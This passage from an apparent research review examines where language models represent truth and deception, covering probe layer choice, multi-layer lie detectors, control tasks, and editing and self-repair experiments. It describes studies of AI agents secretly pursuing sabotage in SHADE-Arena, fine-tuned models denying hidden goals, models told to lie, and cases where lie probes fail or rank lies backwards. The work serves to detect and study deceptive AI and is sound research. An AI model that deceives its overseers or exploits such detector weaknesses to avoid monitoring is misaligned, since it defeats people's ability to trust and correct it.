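The first probe also shows how layer selection can go wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues normally took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data, which for this probe would have been layer 4, probably because the training data differs only in the instruction and even a very early layer can distinguish "honest" from "dishonest". Moving the probe from layer 4 to layer 22, with everything else unchanged, raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 when the prompts differed. But its AUROC fell from 0.472 to 0.438 when the prompt was the same, and from 0.520 to 0.170 when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. The later layer made the probe better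 at detecting what it had learned, which was apparently something other than truth.

### Reading several layers at once

Because the best layer is hard to predict, one option is to combine several. Al Zami and colleagues averaged the scores from 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. For the probe trained on instruction pairs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.778 at layer 40 to 0.807. For every direction that used no labelled lies, the average was worse than layer 40 alone. Averaging therefore protects against choosing a bad layer, but it doesn't reliably beat a good one. If some layers rank a kind of lie backwards, the result also depends on which layers' scores are most spread out.

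Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built multi-layer reading into their detectors from the start. They used six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and trained four designs on the same dataset of about 153,000 examples:

- LinearEnsemble trains a linear probe on the last token at each layer and averages the six scores.
- MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks.
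- EFC combines all six layers at every token of the final exchange, then uses the average and the covariance over those tokens.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

The two ensembles include a layer only if its training loss is below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.69. This rule doesn't use test results, so it avoids the problem of choosing layers after seeing their test results. In the final probes, all six layers met the threshold.

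The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored two possible answers. The final score is

score = probe score after "No." − probe score after "Yes."

In an invented example, an honest transcript scores 0.90 after "No." and 0.85 after "Yes.", while a dishonest one scores 0.40 and 0.05. The "No." scores alone would rank the honest transcript as more suspicious. Subtracting the "Yes." score from the "No." score gives 0.05 for the honest transcript and 0.35 for the dishonest one, which ranks them correctly. The subtraction addresses a weakness of reading "No." alone by removing much of what the transcript contributes to the score regardless of the answer.

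On the best-performing model, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cutoff using the honest steps of the test itself. This is an easier condition than the one for the probe that missed all 139 denials, whose cutoff came from unrelated text.

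The probes that read more tokens had a smaller advantage on new tasks than on the training data. On held-out examples from the training set, the axial and EFC probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, while the individual layers of the two ensembles averaged 0.956 and 0.925. On SHADE-Arena, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.98 for the axial and EFC probes, 0.94 for MLPEnsemble and 0.89 for LinearEnsemble. The two ensembles read the same activations, so MLPEnsemble's advantage over LinearEnsemble comes from its more flexible classifier. The axial and EFC probes read more tokens and also combine the layers differently, so their further advantage can't be attributed to either difference alone. None of the four reads just one layer, so the comparison can't show how much reading six layers helps.

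The amount of training data had a clearer effect. With the layers and tokens fixed, performance on SHADE-Arena improved as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to the full 153,000, and it hadn't levelled off by then. The wording of the follow-up question mattered mostly for small models. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

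Keeping the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the small Nemotron-3 Nano, the opposite of its effect in Aletheia's Quest. On the much larger Nemotron-3 Ultra, it changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

The same designs also did well on a stricter version of the test with identical denials, in which the question was the same too, unlike in the Liars' Bench denials. Two fine-tuned models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one denial was true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, yet the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight fine-tuned models, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. Comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying a lie did about as well, at 0.913.

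## Comparing the experiments and what a location can show

The experiments so far put the best layer anywhere from an eighth to four fifths of the way through a model. Much of this spread is because the studies measure different things. The table below gives their layers as fractions of the model's depth. "Fixed" means the experiment read only that token, so it doesn't show that the token is the best one.

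| Study | Model | Label or behaviour | Method | Depth | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | LLaMA-2-7B | Statement is true | Probe | 0.50, the earliest tested | Last (fixed) |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fact is true | Probe | From 0.13 | Full stop (fixed) |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Equation is correct | Probe | Late layers | Full stop (fixed) |
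| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | TRUE or FALSE verdict | Swapping activations | 0.20–0.35 | Last word and full stop |
| Ni and colleagues | Vicuna-33B | Claim fits a description | Tracing and changing heads | 0.23–0.25 | Last word of the claim |
| Chauhan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, DeepSeek | Content of a stated fact | Swapping activations | 0.33, 0.17 | First full stop |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 | Yes or No answer | Training a direction that flips it | 0.60–0.75 | Last of the prompt |
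| Li, Patel and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Written answer is true | Probes on heads | 0.44 | Last (fixed) |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Model's own answer is correct | Probe | Middle to late | Exact answer, or the next token |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Model's own answer is correct | Small transformer | 0.44, 0.71, 0.80 | Many at once |
| Campbell and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70B-chat | Verdict when told to lie | Swapping head outputs | 0.24–0.29 | Last 25 |
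| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Statement is true, honest and lying runs | Comparing directions | Change starts at 0.28 | One (fixed) |
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Quality of a lie | Blocking attention, zeroing | 0.31–0.41 | Template |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Reply is a lie | Direction from role-play | 0.45, the peak for transfer between kinds of lie | Average over the reply |

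The depths are approximate because some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1. This shifts the depth by 0.08 in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but by only 0.01 in an 80-layer model.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments disagree about which tokens represent truth mostly because their labels differ. Some label the truth of a statement, while others label the correctness of the model's own answer or the preparation of a lie, and the model processes these at different points in a text. The findings about the full stop, the answer tokens and the template tokens therefore don't contradict each other.

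The difficulty of the task strongly affects depth. The two rows from Poulis and colleagues are the cleanest comparison in the table, because they share a model, a token and a method and differ only in the statements. Equations need much later layers than plain facts.

When a prompt asks for a verdict, one can also read or change the model's planned answer at the end of the prompt. This probably explains why Yu and colleagues got their strongest effects in such late layers. Campbell and colleagues also asked for a verdict, but the layers they changed are less than a third of the way through the model. They made changes at 25 tokens at once, and changing only the last one hardly helped. Their swap probably affects information about the instruction to lie before it reaches the last token, while the directions that Yu and colleagues trained act on a nearly finished answer.

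Probing and swapping can also give different depths for the same information. In LLaMA-2-13B, swapping the activation over the full stop has little effect after about layer 14. But Marks and Tegmark report that their plots of true and false statements look much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers. By the later of these layers, attention heads have presumably copied the information to the end of the prompt, so swapping the activation over the full stop no longer matters. The information also stays in the residual stream over the full stop, where a probe can still read it.

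Some differences between models remain. Al Zami and colleagues compared their persona direction with probes each trained on a single kind of lie, at 16 depths in four models. The persona direction transferred better to other kinds of lie than the probes did at all 16 depths in Llama, but at only 9 in Mistral, 7 in Gemma and 6 in Qwen. Each model had its own set of lies, which may account for part of the difference.

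### Directions that read equally well but act differently

Even an almost perfectly accurate probe doesn't establish that the model computes whether a statement is true in the cell the probe reads. Two results show how weak the evidence from an accurate probe can be.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to steer Llama-3.3-70B in 27 role-play scenarios, each of which gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the persona direction at the middle layer lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 is full disclosure. Adding the direction of a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions changed the score by only −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.04, although both directions had detected lies in a separate set almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971. The persona direction may not act on a representation of lying, because the steered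 answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters. An AI assistant was the only rater, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect in LLaMA-2-13B. A difference in means computed from statements of the form "x is larger than y" shifted the model's true/false outputs on Spanish translations, with normalized indirect effects (NIEs) of 0.71 and 0.79. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but lowered the NIEs to 0.26 and 0.53, a result they could not explain.

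### Controls for probes

A probe may also succeed because it is good at learning labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took issue with Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers. They prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the skill, they train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, for example, the control task gives each distinct word a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears. Then

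selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A low value means that the probe could have done well by memorising.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure's assumption that activations can't contain the random labels and that the probe must therefore have learned them by itself. The paper's own method reached 74.5% on such a control task, only 19.8 points less than on real parts of speech, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. An activation over "dog" normally identifies the word, so a probe that extracts this information well will seem unselective.

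Control tasks need some adaptation for truth. If every statement gets its own random label, any probe scores about 50% on new statements, so selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy. Giving each country a random label would be more useful. A probe on the last word could probably learn these labels easily, while a probe on the full stop could learn them only if the country's identity had reached that position.

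Even high selectivity doesn't show which property a probe detects. On plain statements, a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would be just as selective as one that detects truth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) claims that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong when that property is truth.

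Recent controls instead test specific alternative explanations for a probe's accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. At the layers it focuses on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. The same control would suit any truth probe that is applied to several tokens of a reply.

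Al Zami and colleagues used another control on a version of Llama fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny it. Their knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 on the original model's activations for the same transcripts, so the wording of the transcripts can't explain the whole signal. But random directions reached 0.824 on the fine-tuned model, only 0.037 lower than the knowledge direction, and the corresponding test on Mistral failed with an AUROC of 0.440.

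### Interventions that work in the wrong place

Changing the model avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a fact is where it seems to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly.

To locate a fact, they added random noise to the embeddings of its subject, for instance "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the original MLP outputs over one token, five layers at a time, and measured

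(probability with restored outputs − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

A value of 1 means that restoring the outputs fully recovers the answer. ROME, the method used to change a fact, edits the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, the location measure and editing success had a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the location measure raised this to 94.8%.

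These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME succeeded almost completely in every tested layer except the last, with average scores above 96%, so there was little variation to explain within a layer. The last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. When they made editing more like the location test, by requiring the edit to restore the right answer despite the noise, editing success was related to the location results. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

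Wang and Veitch (2025) found much the same for truthfulness. Their optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as edits to the heads with the most accurate probes.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an intervention can work in a place the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when an experimenter swaps only one direction of an activation instead of the whole vector. Suppose a component's activation has two entries. The first is 1 for the Toronto sentence and −1 for the Chicago sentence, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both, but would push the answer towards TRUE if it were positive.

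- Swapping the whole activation changes (−1, 0) into (1, 0), and the answer stays the same.
- Swapping only the part along the direction (1, 1) changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the answer moves towards TRUE.

The direction (1, 1) combines an entry that differs between the two sentences but has no influence on the verdict with an entry that influences the verdict but never varies in normal use. The direction therefore separates the sentences and changes the verdict, which makes it look like a truth direction.

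Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. Using gradient descent, they found a direction in an MLP layer that changed the answer, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found it in factual recall and showed that edits like ROME's can work the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts in so many layers.

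The problem doesn't affect the cell-by-cell search in LLaMA-2, because it swapped whole vectors. Makelov and colleagues also argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to it than directions inside MLPs. Yu and colleagues worked in the residual stream, but they trained their directions specifically to flip the answer, and most of these had little in common with the difference in means. Swapping the whole activation at the same place would help check such directions.

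### Components that compensate

Disabling a component does not always reveal its role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers and found that another layer often made up for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to work without them.

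*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 2 to the logit of the right token and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5. The paper measured this repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of training text. For many heads in later layers, the components after them made up part of the loss. The same was true in other model families and sizes.

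Compensation doesn't require a special backup mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which three heads copy a name to the output and two later heads suppress copied names. When the three copying heads are disabled, the later heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the compensation.

Experiments that disable heads may therefore understate what the heads normally contribute. This applies to the five label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues removed, and to the True and False heads in Vicuna, where most answers did not change after the intervention. A null result is even harder to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or the model may have compensated for its loss.

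### A single judgment that adapts to the instruction

With these limits in mind, the experiments support two quite different accounts of what a model computes. On one account, it judges a statement in four steps:

1. It retrieves what it has stored about the subject, such as the country that Chicago is in.
2. It compares this with what the statement claims.
3. It stores the result over a late token, such as the last word or the full stop.
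4. It adapts the result to the instruction, for example by reversing it when told to lie.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model compares the word it predicted with the word that actually appears, as their toy model does. In Llama-3-8B, their classifiers for true and false sentences were most accurate at layer 11 of 32, a relative depth of 0.34. This is close to the depth at which swapping the full stop still affects LLaMA-2-13B.

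Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that the judgment becomes more general with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, plain and negated city statements separate in opposite directions. Around layer 12 the two directions are perpendicular, and in later layers they align. We would expect this if the model first matched the city with the country and then accounted for "not". Scale seems to have a similar effect, since "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in the 13B model but in a shared direction in the 70B model.

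GPT-2 provides an example of storage. Chauhan and colleagues found that it could still answer well if they kept only the full stops at layer 7, or only the question mark from layer 7 onwards. They suggest that the information moves from the full stops to the question mark at that layer. Gemma showed no such pattern, so a general account of storage can't require late punctuation.

This account best explains what happens when a model is told to lie. The truth directions in honest and lying runs start out similar and then diverge. Copying the outputs of the 46 heads that Campbell and colleagues identified also changes accuracy, whether from an honest run into a lying one or the reverse. Copying from a lying run into an honest one lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5% on scientific facts and from 98.4% to 9.3% on companies, but only from 83.9% to 48.2% on cities.

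Yang and colleagues also looked at runs in which the model was told to lie but failed. The activations in these runs resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying runs, and those of honest runs along the direction that separates successful from failed lies. So the activations seem to represent the instruction separately from whether the model follows it. However, failed lies may resemble honest runs along the second direction only because both end in the correct answer.

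The biggest problem for the account is that probes transfer poorly. If every comparison ended in the same kind of stored result, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting over two cities was close to chance on five cities, although a new probe found a signal in the five-city activations. The order of the steps is also doubtful in some cases. In Chen and colleagues' study of sycophancy, the user's opinion reached the last token before the model had selected an answer. In the logic puzzles of *A Implies B*, most of the computation took place only after the model had read the question.

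### Several signals and no general judgment

On the other account, the model has no general truth judgment. It has separate signals for whether a city and a country belong together, whether an equation holds, its confidence in an answer, and the role it is playing. Each signal correlates with truth on some set of texts, and a probe learns whichever signals predict truth in its training data. Predicting the next word rarely requires more than these signals. Orgad and colleagues favour a similar view, and conclude from their transfer tests that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

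Much of the evidence for a single judgment also fits this account. Ni and colleagues interpret their True and False heads as representing an abstract notion of truth, but a signal for whether two things match would produce the same results. A late reversal when the model is told to lie could come from a separate signal for the planned answer.

The failures of lie detectors are the best evidence for separate signals. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one kind of lie in Llama-3.3-70B, the average AUROC was 0.983 on new examples of the same kind but 0.732 on other kinds. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test lies, it was below 0.5, meaning that the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A weak shared signal could explain a drop in performance, but not this reversal. Separate signals also explain why asking Llama-3.1-8B for a verdict gives almost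 perpendicular truth directions for the same facts.

Transfer between tasks with little in common is hard to explain if the probes detect unrelated signals. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. A direction derived from city statements nearly reversed the 13B model's true-or-false judgments on the same translations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple equations worked on facts about cities. The signals might all include some measure of how well a statement fits the model's predictions, but that measure would be close to the comparison step in the other account.

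A probe can work on every task in its training mixture even if the tasks share no truth signal. For example, if truth lies along direction *a* for one task and a perpendicular direction *b* for another, a probe with weights *a* + *b* can work on both. Performance on a task left out of the training data is more informative. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on all but one of their kinds of lie and tested them on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single kind, so at least some kinds of lie must have signals in common.
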